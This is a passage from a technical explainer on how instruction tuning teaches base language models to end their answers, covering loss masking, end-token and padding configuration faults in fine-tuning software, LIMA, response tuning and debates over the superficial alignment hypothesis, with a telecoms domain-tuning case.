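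| 8 | Paris | Yes |
| 9 | . | Yes |
| 10 | Turn-end token | Yes |

Loss masking excludes the first seven tokens from the loss. The software usually does this by giving those positions a target of −100, which the loss calculation skips. The tokens remain in the input, and the model uses all of them to predict "Paris". The same turn-end token appears at positions 6 and 10, but the model is trained to predict it only at position 10, where it closes the answer.

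Suppose the base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, the full stop after it 0.90, and the turn-end token after that 0.30. The three penalties are 0.22, 0.11 and 1.20. In this example, nearly four-fifths of the loss comes from the turn-end token, because the model already gave the answer a high probability before tuning.

Masking the prompt also stops long instructions from dominating the training. Raschka describes an example with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens. Without a mask, about 95% of the targets are in the prompt. An end token after the response would be one target in 1,051 without the mask and one in 51 with it.

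In a conversation with several exchanges, developers can train on every assistant message, or use the earlier ones only as context and train on the last. They normally mask results from outside tools, since the model won't have to write those.

#### Is the mask necessary?

A model can learn to stop without the mask, because the token after the answer is a training target whether or not the question is one too. Without the mask, the model also learns to write users' questions, which an assistant doesn't need to do, but this doesn't conflict with what it learns about stopping.

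Masking the instruction is the convention, but Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) question whether it is the best choice. Huerta-Enochian and Ko, in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tried giving the prompt tokens a reduced weight instead of none. For models tuned on data with short responses, this weight measurably affected performance, but the relationship was curved, so more weight wasn't simply better or worse. Both studies concern the general quality of responses, and neither gives a reason to mask the end token.

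### One training step in the "Paris." example

In the earlier example, a base model had just written "Paris." The turn-end token now replaces the end token, with the same probability of 0.30.

The gradient measures how much the loss would rise if a token's score, or logit, rose slightly. For this type of loss, it has a simple form:

gradient for a token = its probability − 1 if it is the correct next token, or its probability − 0 if it isn't

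The correct next token is the end token, so the gradients are:

| Next token | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| End token | 0.30 | 0.30 − 1 = −0.70 |
| New line | 0.55 | +0.55 |
| All other tokens combined | 0.15 | +0.15 |

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. The end token's score goes up, and the new line's goes down by almost as much. The new line's score falls the most because it was the most probable wrong token.

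If training could change the scores directly and subtracted the full gradient once, with all the other tokens treated as one, the end token's probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.58 and the new line's would fall from 0.55 to 0.30. That one step would be enough for greedy decoding to stop after "Paris."

Real training is slower because it adjusts the network's weights in much smaller steps. But all the scores depend on those weights, so changing them to raise the end token's score after "Paris." also affects its score after other answers that the network represents similarly. The model can therefore learn to stop after those answers too.

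Once the end token's probability reaches 0.95, its loss has fallen from 1.20 to 0.05 and its gradient is only −0.05, so further examples like this one change little. Greedy decoding always stops here, but sampling still continues 5% of the time. If h, the probability of ending, has stayed at 0.001 at every later step, sampling produces an average of 50 extra tokens, down from 700 before tuning.

### Why a finished answer is now an ending

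On the web page with 20 questions, the end token followed only one of the answers, so training settled at an h of 5%.

Suppose developers split that page into 20 separate pairs, without changing the questions, the answers or the training method. The end token now follows all 20 answers, and nothing in the data lowers its score at those positions. A model that gave the end token a 95% chance after every answer would have an average penalty of about 2.85 per answer on the original page, but only 0.05 on the separate pairs.

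Even if all 20 questions belong to one long conversation, the template puts a turn-end token after each answer, before the marker that opens the user's next message. The model learns to produce that token after an answer, and in use the software stops there and waits for a real user. Olmo 3's midtraining data had blank lines in place of the special tokens, so it couldn't teach the model to produce a turn-end token.

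The tokens before the end token teach the model not to stop too soon. After "Paris", the correct next token in the example is a full stop, so training lowers the end token's score at that position. In a 200-token response, the end token is wrong at 200 positions and right only at the one that follows. The model has to learn to tell these positions apart, and it can use the instruction to do so. For example, a response that has listed three names is complete if the instruction asked for three names, but not if it asked for an essay.

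The people or models that wrote the responses therefore determine what counts as a complete answer. If they always followed a one-word answer with a paragraph of background, no response in the training data would end at "Paris.", and h would stay low after it.

### From FLAN and T0 to a current recipe

Training one model on many tasks is older than instruction tuning, but two projects in 2021, Google's FLAN and the BigScience collaboration's T0, made it a standard way to prepare large language models. They rewrote examples from existing datasets for tasks such as summarisation and sentiment classification as instructions with responses, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as putting a wide range of tasks into a common format. Many of the responses were only a label or a short phrase.

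In 2022, InstructGPT moved closer to ordinary use with human demonstrations that responded to the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers made. Hewitt and colleagues say that after ChatGPT appeared later that year, developers concentrated on datasets that reflected what users might want rather than on the standard tasks of language research.

The basic procedure now takes a few lines of code. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, part of the documentation for version 1.12 of its training library TRL, shows how to tune Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a base model with 600 million parameters. The example uses Capybara, a small and varied collection of conversations, and the chat template from another model, SmolLM3. By default, the software goes through the data three times and truncates sequences longer than 1,024 tokens.

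The example leaves the option to train only on the assistant's messages off, which is the default, so for whole conversations the software trains on the users' messages too. Hugging Face's sample output still ends after one answer. Asked for the capital of France in one word, the tuned model replies, "The capital of France is Paris." The reply is six words long, so the model had learned to end an answer without learning to follow every instruction about its length.

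### Why LIMA added a turn-end token

A base model already has an end token, so developers can put it after each response, as Hewitt and colleagues did. LIMA, a 2023 project that tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, instead added a new token to close every message. The new token stops generation in the same way as the old one, but was meant to avoid confusion with any other meaning the model had attached to the end token in pretraining.

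Pretraining can give that token several meanings. With ordinary packing, an unrelated document usually follows it, whereas the next message in a conversation depends heavily on what came before. In Gopher's training data, it could also follow an extract cut off mid-sentence. A new token has none of these associations, so the tuning data alone determine its meaning.

The end token from pretraining can still mark the end of a message. Zephyr's template puts it after every message, including the user's, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's puts it after each of the assistant's. Both models handle conversations with several turns, so tuning can apparently override much of what a model learned about the token earlier, at least when it appears between chat markers.

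Using a separate token to mark the end of an answer adds two requirements. The network must learn to produce a token it has rarely or never encountered, and the software must be configured to stop when that token appears. Several common faults arise when either requirement isn't met.

### When a tuned model can't stop

If a tuned model keeps generating text after its answer, it may not be producing the end token, or the software may be ignoring the token. Both problems look the same on screen because software normally hides special tokens. Displaying these tokens in the raw output shows which problem it is.

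#### The software watches for a different token

Soon after Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, users found that its instruction-tuned version kept replying to its own output. Techinix posted an example in *Not stopping after first generation*. After the requested response, the model generated an apology for a mistake nobody had pointed out, followed by a corrected version. It then generated a thank-you to itself, a request for more text, a statement that it was waiting, and eventually a goodbye. Techinix added that the base version didn't do this.

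The raw output contains 20 turn-end tokens, one after each message, so the model had learned to end its turn and did so after its first response. But the software was set to stop only at the token that ends a document. It therefore kept running the model after the turn-end token, and the likely continuation was another message.

Another user solved the problem by giving the software a list of stop tokens that included the turn-end token. Meta then corrected the model's settings. Five days later, hypocoristique proposed the same correction elsewhere (*Fix eos_token in tokenizer_config.json*), which suggests that copies of the model could keep the error after Meta fixed the original.

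People who tune a Qwen base model can create this fault. The base model comes with a chat template that closes messages with a turn-end token, but its settings use a different token to mark the end of the sequence. Hugging Face instructs users to set TRL's `eos_token` option to the template's turn-end token so that responses end correctly. For a model without a chat template, a function in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* copies one in, adds any missing tokens to the vocabulary, and sets the same end token for the model and its tokenizer (the program that converts text to tokens).

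The end token can appear in several files, so users can easily change the wrong setting. Forgather explains that the generation function in Hugging Face's library stops at the end tokens listed in the model's generation configuration. The tokenizer's end token doesn't affect it, and neither does the one in the main model configuration if a separate generation configuration exists. Printing `model.generation_config.eos_token_id` shows which tokens will stop the output. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.x models have three.

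The post *P-tuned Phi-2 produces open ended, repeating, responses* describes this problem in a Phi-2 model trained to label complaints on Twitter, which produced "complaintaintcomplaintaint". Setting the end token in the main configuration had no effect, but passing it directly to the generation function fixed the problem.

These changes don't help if the raw output contains no turn-end token, as a reply in *How to convert from base to instruct* points out to someone whose Llama model wouldn't end its responses. Editing the configuration files after training can't teach the model to produce a token missing from the training examples.

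#### The training examples have no end token

Some training software doesn't add the end token automatically. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, vwxyzjn reported that models tuned with an earlier version of TRL sometimes never learned to stop. The dataset contained complete conversations as plain text, and the software didn't add an end token to them.

The fault was hard to spot because end tokens did appear in the training batches, but only as padding. Each token has an attention mask value, 1 for real content and 0 for padding, and every end token had a 0. vwxyzjn fixed this with a template that adds an end token after the last message. In the repaired batches, the first end token had a 1 and only the later ones were padding.

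#### Padding hides the end token

Even when every example finishes with an end token, the training software may mask that token from the loss if it is also the padding token.

A reply in *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?* explains that many base models have no padding token because packing fills every training sequence. Instruction tuning often uses separate examples of different lengths, so the software has to pad the shorter ones, and it uses the end token to do so.

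Suppose the answer "Paris." is followed by its end token and three tokens of padding. The result depends on how the software finds the padding:

| Token | Software masks every copy of the padding token | Software masks only the padding positions |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Trained | Trained |
| . | Trained | Trained |
| End token after the answer | Masked | Trained |
| Three padding tokens | Masked | Masked |

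In the middle column, the model gets no training on the ending. This has the same effect as Baidu's pretraining error, and the model typically writes good answers but then keeps generating text until it reaches the length limit.

The simplest fix is to use a separate token for padding. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* told users to do this because otherwise the model might not learn to predict the end token properly. Another option is to keep the shared token but leave its first copy in each example unmasked, as code posted in the Falcon thread does. This works for examples with one response, but in a longer conversation that uses the same token after every message, the first copy may mark the end of the user's question rather than the model's answer.

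TRL still uses the end token for padding if the model has no padding token. Its current documentation describes masking the positions that contain padding, as in the right-hand column, which should keep the answer's real end token in the loss. A shared token is therefore a warning sign but doesn't prove there is a fault.

Using the same token for padding and end of text doesn't always keep a model from ending its turns, either. In *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 examined a published model that seemed able to end its turns even though its training recipe appeared to mask the end tokens in this way, and asked whether the developers had done something to prevent the problem. Another possibility is that the base model already gave the end token a high probability after an answer, and a short period of tuning didn't lower it.

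#### The end of the example is missing

Software that limits the length of training examples can cut off their endings. TRL keeps the first 1,024 tokens by default and discards the rest. If an instruction has 600 tokens and its response has 500, the end token brings the total to 1,101. TRL removes the last 77, including the end token.

A user tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked about losing the end-of-sequence token to truncation in *eos token is truncated when max_length is shorter than the total input*. The reply recommended removing whole messages when a conversation is too long, so that none are left incomplete. But it also argued that cutting a message short shouldn't matter as long as the target for the last remaining token is the token that followed it in the original conversation.

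If the length limit on training examples cuts off a single response before its end token, that response doesn't teach the model to stop in the wrong place, and its other tokens are still useful. But when the limit removes many endings, long responses contribute thousands of positions that lower the end token's score and none that raise it. The model then learns to stop only from the short responses, so it may end short answers well but run on after long ones.

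Adding an end token where a training example was cut off would be worse, because the model would learn to stop mid-sentence. An output that breaks off well before the length limit could be a sign of this.

A higher limit solves the problem if the computer has enough memory, and setting `max_length` to `None` turns truncation off. When developers pack several examples into one sequence, TRL's default method discards whatever doesn't fit. Hugging Face also offers a method that splits a long example into pieces and keeps them all. This keeps the end token in the training data, but the model has to predict it without the earlier part of the response.

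The user's template had another mistake, according to the same reply. As written in the question, it ended each message with the token that should start one. A model tuned on those examples would learn to end its answers with the opening token, so software that stops generation at the turn-end token would let it continue.

#### The new token never gets trained

Many people tune models with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, because it needs much less memory than full training. Hugging Face's *LoRA* explains that the method freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose product is added to those weights. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, a pair of rank 16 has 65,536 numbers to train instead of about 4.2 million.

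By default, Hugging Face's software adds these small matrices only to parts of the attention layers. It doesn't add them to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, or to the output layer, which gives each token its score. A newly added turn-end token can therefore keep its starting values throughout training.

The post *Special tokens & Embeddings requries grad?* describes this problem in a small Gemma model. After many training steps, the embeddings of the new special tokens hadn't changed, and the model never generated any of them. In such a case, the model would keep generating text after its answer even if the examples and the loss mask were both correct.

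LoRA can partly compensate, because the attention layers still learn and can change the internal state that the output layer uses to calculate its scores. But the output layer's weights for the new token are fixed and may be close to random, which makes it hard to raise that token's score when needed without disturbing the scores of other tokens.

The solution posted in the thread was to train the embedding and output layers as well. The `modules_to_save` option, described in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, trains the chosen layers in full alongside LoRA. This can use a lot of memory because the embedding and output layers have a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Another method, described in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, trains only the rows for chosen tokens. In preliminary tests with Gemma 2 2B, it used about 4 gigabytes less memory than training the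 whole embedding matrix.

Developers can avoid the problem by closing messages with a token the base model was already trained on, as Zephyr does. They can also start from an instruction-tuned model, whose turn-end token already works.

#### The mask leaves out the turn-end token

A template can contain the right token in the right place and still fail if the software ends the trained text too early. To train only on the assistant's messages, TRL uses invisible marks in the template to find where each one begins and ends. Most published templates lack these marks, so TRL replaces the templates of well-known model families with its own versions.

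Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a guide to these replacement templates, shows that the marks around the trained text must be placed carefully. The LFM2 template excludes the marker that opens the assistant's message from the trained text, since the software will supply it, but includes the turn-end token, because the model "must learn to produce and to stop on" it. Cohere's template needed a larger change because it added the turn-end token in one shared step after every message. TRL's version adds the token separately for each speaker so that the assistant's copy can count as trained text. Users have to add the marks themselves for model families that TRL doesn't recognise.

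Before a long training run, Raschka recommends printing the tokens in one batch, their targets and whether each target counts towards the loss. The last word of the response and the end token after it should both count, and the padding shouldn't. This check also reveals targets that are off by one position. Many programs shift the targets by one token so that the model learns to predict the next token. If the developer has already shifted them, the model is trained to predict the token after next. In the "Paris." example, it would learn to end its turn straight after "Paris", without the full stop.

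Inspecting the batch won't reveal an embedding that never changes or a setting that has the wrong token. To find these problems, Raschka suggests generating a few responses with greedy decoding and reading the raw tokens before any software cleans them up.

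## How small a change makes a base model follow instructions

Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions and suitable responses in a consistent style, with an end token after each response. To find out how much of this a base model needs, researchers have shrunk the training data, left out parts of it or replaced training altogether.

### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on just 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, with no preference training. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew the other 50 from a research dataset. The prompts varied widely, but nearly all the training responses read like those of a helpful assistant.

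Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65% with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a Llama model of the same size tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 pairs. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's responses by hand, and 44 met the prompt's requirements.

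The project tested what Zhou and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text as a quiz, a forum thread or a helpful reply, and on this view tuning mainly makes it produce the helpful reply.

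Stopping after the answer is part of that format. LIMA's responses averaged about 685 tokens, so about one training target in 686 was the turn-end token that closed a response. The researchers kept a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth pass through the data, so it had trained on at most 10,000 response endings. The true number was probably a little lower, because they trimmed texts longer than 2,048 tokens. The wikiHow articles averaged 1,811 tokens, so some of them must have lost their endings.

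Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the helpfulness ratings that ChatGPT gave its answers. Filtering the examples for quality raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale, and more varied prompts also helped.

LIMA needed some multi-turn examples to handle conversations reliably. Its original data had none, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added 30 conversations and repeated the tuning, it failed on 1 of 46 turns.

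### Where tuned and base models differ

If tuning mostly changes style, a tuned model and its base model should agree on most tokens. Lin and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They had the chat version answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At each position in a response, they gave the base model the request and the response so far, then checked how it ranked the chat version's next token.

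The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to apologies and refusals. In a response about the Chihuahua, the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length were mostly the base model's first choices. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

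The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the rest of the answer fluently. But if the first token after a question starts another question, the model may never get to the answer it could have written.

The comparison makes the base model look more capable than it is in use, because at every position it continues text that the tuned model wrote. It is also a poor measure of stopping. Two models could agree on every ordinary token of a 200-token response, which is more than 99% of the positions, even if only one of them stopped at the end.

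A high rate of agreement also doesn't mean that the remaining differences are simple. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might make the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which of its other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

### Training on responses without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues therefore tried much cruder changes than instruction tuning. They compared each altered model with the same base model tuned normally on LIMA's data, which by then had 1,030 examples. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges two responses to the same instruction and the win rate is adjusted for response length. A win rate of 50% would mean the altered model was as good as the normally tuned one. Untuned Llama 2 7B had a win rate of 2.4%.

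The first experiment used a method called response tuning, which keeps the objective of instruction tuning but removes the instructions from the training data. The model trained only on good responses, each followed by an end token. In the test, it received instructions as usual and won 43.3% of the time.

Some of LIMA's responses begin by restating the question, which could have revealed the instructions. GPT-4 identified 99 of these and rewrote them without the restatement. A second base model, OLMo 7B, won 43.3% of the time when trained on the rewritten responses, compared with 43.7% when trained on the originals. Llama 2 still won 41.8% of the time when the speaker labels were the letters A and B.

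#### Why this can work

The base model may already associate instructions with their responses. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs from the Alpaca data and compared the probability of an instruction's own response with that of a response to another instruction. Llama 2 7B gave the right response a higher probability 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% after it. Guessing would give 50%. The base model's figure may be an underestimate, because the probability of a whole response shrinks with each token, so a wrong response can get a higher probability just because it is shorter.

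A base model can rank the right response above a wrong one and still not answer, if another continuation is more probable than either. Suppose it gives another question a probability of 95%, the right response 4% and a response to a different instruction 1%. If response tuning makes both responses 100 times as likely relative to another question, the probabilities become 16%, 67% and 17%. The right response is still four times as likely as the wrong one, but it is now also the most likely continuation.

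#### What the instructions add

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently tested the same idea with four newer base models and three datasets. Human raters found most of the responses acceptable, including 84% from Gemma 2 2B and 90% from Gemma 2 9B. These two models won about 38% and 40% of the time against versions tuned on full instruction-response pairs.

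Models tuned only on responses missed details of a request more often than instruction-tuned models did. On a test that breaks instructions into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of them after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning. One prompt asked for physics exam questions, each followed by its keywords in brackets. The response-tuned model put the keywords first and ended each question with an unrequested note asking for a brief explanation and an example. Pairing instructions with responses therefore helps a model follow the details of a request, even though the model can give a reasonable answer without it.

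### Training on a single task

Response tuning still shows the model a wide range of good responses. In their second experiment, Hewitt and colleagues kept the instructions but trained each model on only one kind of task, then tested it on general requests. The figures are win rates against the normally tuned model:

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
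| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Even a model trained only to write poems answered in ordinary prose when the researchers asked how US states got their names. The model trained on recipes began with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists in its training data, and then gave a fairly coherent answer. Only the model trained on chess games kept to its training task, responding to almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all chess games start with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to predict.

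The mathematics model was tuned on GSM8K, where solutions end with four hash marks and the final number. On most unrelated instructions, the model answered in a normal style but still ended with four hash marks and a number. It had applied the ending it learned to subjects that weren't in its tuning data.

The chess result shows that learning to end an output isn't enough to make a model follow instructions. The chess data used the same format as the other tasks, with an end token after each game, yet the chess-trained Llama 2 did no better than the base model. A model that responds to a question about state names with a chess game hasn't answered the question, even if it stops when the game is over.

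### Three hand-written rules

The last experiment used no training at all. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities as it generates text. For a possible next token w after the text x, the new probability is

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each rule adds to or subtracts from a token's score, and adding r to the score multiplies the token's weight by eʳ before the rescaling.

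- The end token's score rises by 0.06 with each token of the response.
- Every token that has already appeared loses 1.5. In the published code, this includes the tokens of the instruction, which also discourages the model from repeating the question.
- Fifteen fixed tokens get the same change at every step. For example, "I" loses 5 and "should" loses 6, because the base model tended to use such words in mistaken refusals. Symbols for lists and headings gain 1.

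With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of the time, slightly more than after training on the mathematics problems.

#### What the end-token rule does

The first rule multiplies the end token's weight by about 20 after 50 tokens, 400 after 100 and 160,000 after 200. This multiplier doesn't depend on whether the answer is complete. The output is still more likely to end at a sensible point, because the rule multiplies the base model's probability of ending, which is higher at such points.

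The table applies this rule alone, with greedy decoding. The probabilities are invented, and the first row reuses those from the "Paris." example.

| Position in the text | Base probability of the end token | Most probable other token | Output ends here if the response has at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a complete answer | 0.30 | 0.55 | 11 tokens |
| After a sentence in the middle of an answer | 0.01 | 0.30 | 57 tokens |
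| In the middle of a phrase | 0.000001 | 0.90 | 229 tokens |

The rule doesn't stop a model after an answer as short as "Paris.", but instruction tuning can teach a model to stop there. For longer answers, the rule acts as a soft length limit that usually ends the response at a suitable place. According to a comment in the code, all responses ended before 250 tokens in practice.

#### Removing one rule at a time

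| Rules applied to Llama 2 7B | Win rate | Loss from removing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 24.4% | – |
| Without the fixed word changes | 16.3% | 8.1 points |
| Without the repetition penalty | 14.3% | 10.1 points |
| Without the end-token rule | 10.4% | 14.0 points |
| None (base model) | 2.4% | – |

The end-token rule mattered most, which is good evidence that poor stopping was a large part of why the base model's responses were bad. The losses from removing each rule separately add up to 32 points, more than the 22 points gained with all three, so the rules must depend on one another. For example, ending a response on time helps less if the model has already started repeating itself. We therefore can't conclude that stopping accounts for 14 of the 22 points. Without the end-token rule, the other two rules still raised the win rate from 2.4% to 10.4%.

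Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules by hand on 56 practice instructions. But the rules are only a few dozen lines of code and contain no facts about any subject, so any subject knowledge in the model's answers had to come from pretraining.

### Does tuning reveal an ability that is already there?

The simplest explanation for all these results is that a base model can already answer instructions, and that very different changes can make it do so. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call this elicitation, where training makes the model more reliable at something it could already do in a reasonable number of attempts. Creation brings a new behaviour within reach. They argue that many forms of instruction following, format control and style can count as elicitation. Stopping after "Paris." would also count, because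 the base model in the example already did so 30% of the time.

A study of how models track people and objects through a story supports the same conclusion. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, published in 2026, found that instruction tuning raised OLMo 2 models' scores on open-ended questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. On an implicit test of the same ability, tuning brought no improvement, and the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Tuning made the models better at answering questions about the story without improving their ability to track what was in it.

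Hewitt and colleagues' model with the rules won only 24.4% of its comparisons, far from the 50% that would mean parity, and its opponent was tuned on only 1,030 examples. Of the three responses they printed from the model with the rules, they considered only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. When asked about the names of US states, the model described the country's size and early settlers instead. The rules can bring out some ability to answer, but they don't reproduce the effect of instruction tuning.

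#### Instructions in the pretraining data

It would be less surprising that a small change is enough if the base model had already seen instructions and responses in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Llama 2, so they also tested OLMo 7B, whose developers hadn't deliberately included any instruction data, and got similar results. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) lists Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two of the model families An and colleagues used, as having no instruction data in pretraining, unlike Qwen2.5.

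Ordinary web text contains many questions followed by answers, and An and colleagues suggest that models learn to connect the two from sources such as Stack Exchange. This is consistent with the idea that the ability comes from pretraining, and it means that the model has seen the task before tuning.

#### Style and accuracy

Win rates can also make a change in style look like a change in ability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's instructions for judges, preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's responses 0.24% of the time.

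Style also improved faster than accuracy. With only 100 examples, the models had mostly learned the required format, a solution that works through smaller questions, then gives a marker and the final answer. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples rose into the thousands. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification, but their results support its narrower claim about format, which is the part most relevant to stopping.

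Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial by retraining only the output layer of Llama 2 base models to imitate the chat versions. Retraining that layer could change the scores of possible next tokens, including the end token, but not the earlier processing. It reproduced all of the chat versions' improvement on safety tests. It also reproduced an average of 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of the improvement in mathematics.

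One problem asked for the total price of some pastries, which is $694. The base model answered $203, then added "Explanation" and "Hints" sections. With the retrained output layer, it worked through the costs step by step and ended by stating the total, but it made an addition error and gave $894. The chat version got the sum right. In this case, retraining the output layer was enough to fix the form of the answer and stop the extra text, but not to fix the arithmetic.

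#### Measuring the size of the change

The word "superficial" is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes making it precise by measuring the length of the shortest program that can reach a chosen score on a task using the base model. That length includes any prompt, small training set or weight changes in the program, but not the model itself or standard software libraries.

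A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without a program, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. On IFEval, which tests whether responses meet requirements that software can check, the models reached their best scores with programs of little more than 1.25 megabytes. The Olmo 3 models came from the end of the first pretraining stage, before midtraining added instruction data.

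These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. In reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues also argue that the hypothesis requires only that a short program achieve a high score, not that a few examples bring a model to its best possible score. This makes the hypothesis easier to test, but weaker than the claim many readers took from *LIMA*.

Measurements of the weights are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that later training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of a model's weights, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) changed the weights randomly by the same amount as training had. The effective rank again stayed almost the same, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60% to 5%. A nearly constant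 rank therefore doesn't show that a model's abilities have barely changed.

#### Tuning on a much larger scale

LIMA's data came to about 750,000 tokens. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), Hassid, Adi and Schwartz write that developers now use up to hundreds of billions of tokens to train models after pretraining. They doubt that training on this scale only reveals abilities the model already has. If it did, a network with no pretraining should learn almost nothing from it.

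In one experiment, researchers trained networks from random starting values on millions of mathematics and programming questions with worked solutions. A network with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 90.1% for one that was pretrained first. The pretrained base model scored 8.7% without this training, even under relaxed marking. So pretraining helped, but most of the final score was possible without it.

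This contradicts the strongest version of the superficial view, the general rule in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) that later training can't bring out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a base model needs only a small change to answer ordinary questions. Hassid and colleagues tested their networks on the same kinds of problems the networks had trained on, and a network that has learned only competition mathematics has no knowledge of pastries, kickball or the names of US states that a small change could bring out.

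## General-domain instruction tuning as preparation for specialist use

Suppose a hospital trains a base model on a large collection of medical documents to build a small assistant for its staff. The training can teach the model medical facts, but the documents rarely show where an answer ends. A leaflet that gives the maximum daily dose of a painkiller continues with warnings, side effects and storage instructions. A model trained on such leaflets may answer a question about the dose and then continue with the warnings. Telecoms standards and long image captions pose the same problem.

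General-domain instruction data, which pairs instructions with responses for many everyday tasks, can fill this gap. A response about packing a suitcase can teach a model to stop after a complete answer just as a medical one can. Developers then have to decide when to use this data.

### Possible orders of training

In this table, continued pretraining means more next-token training on specialist documents.

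| Order of training | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, general instruction tuning, task tuning | The model can already answer and stop before it trains on the task | It gains few specialist facts, and narrow task data can weaken its general behaviour |
| Base model, continued pretraining, general instruction tuning | The model gains specialist knowledge, then learns to answer with it | The documents take a lot of computing, and instruction tuning can damage some of the knowledge |
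| Maker's tuned model, task tuning | The chat template and turn-end token already work | The team inherits the maker's style and often can't inspect the training data |
| Maker's tuned model, continued pretraining | The team adds knowledge to a working assistant | The documents can undo the instruction tuning |

The last training stage should most affect whether the model stops after an answer, because training on documents lowers the end token's score at that point, while training on instruction pairs raises it.

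### A worked case from telecoms

In *Tele-LLMs*, Maatouk, Ampudia and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on telecoms text, then applied general instruction tuning. The telecoms text contained 2.7 billion tokens from 90,000 research papers, 2,800 technical standards, 19,500 Wikipedia articles and 740,000 web pages. The average paper had about 12,000 tokens and the average standard about 31,000. If an end token followed each document, the standards had on average one end token per 31,000 tokens, and it came after a whole specification rather than an answer to a question.

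The researchers first tried LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights. With Gemma 2B, it soon stopped helping, and with Llama 3 8B, it barely changed the training loss. So they trained all the weights, going through the documents twice and adding 5% general web text to limit forgetting. Scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed. Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 14% to 24%, which the researchers attribute to the equations in the telecoms documents.

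Instruction tuning made one pass through about 200,000 samples from two public datasets, Alpaca and Open-Instruct, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per sequence. That is at most 410 million tokens, compared with about 5.5 billion in the telecoms stage.

For the test, another language model, Mixtral, wrote open-ended questions based on the documents. The models answered with greedy decoding, up to 100 new tokens, after a prompt with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". Mixtral then compared each answer with a reference answer. The table gives the percentage it judged correct:

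| Model | Base | Base plus telecoms documents | Telecoms documents, then instruction tuning | Maker's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 8.26 | 11.37 | 17.40 | 15.42 |
| Gemma 2B | 13.59 | 17.07 | 27.78 | 19.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15.10 | 17.34 | 25.46 | 22.30 |
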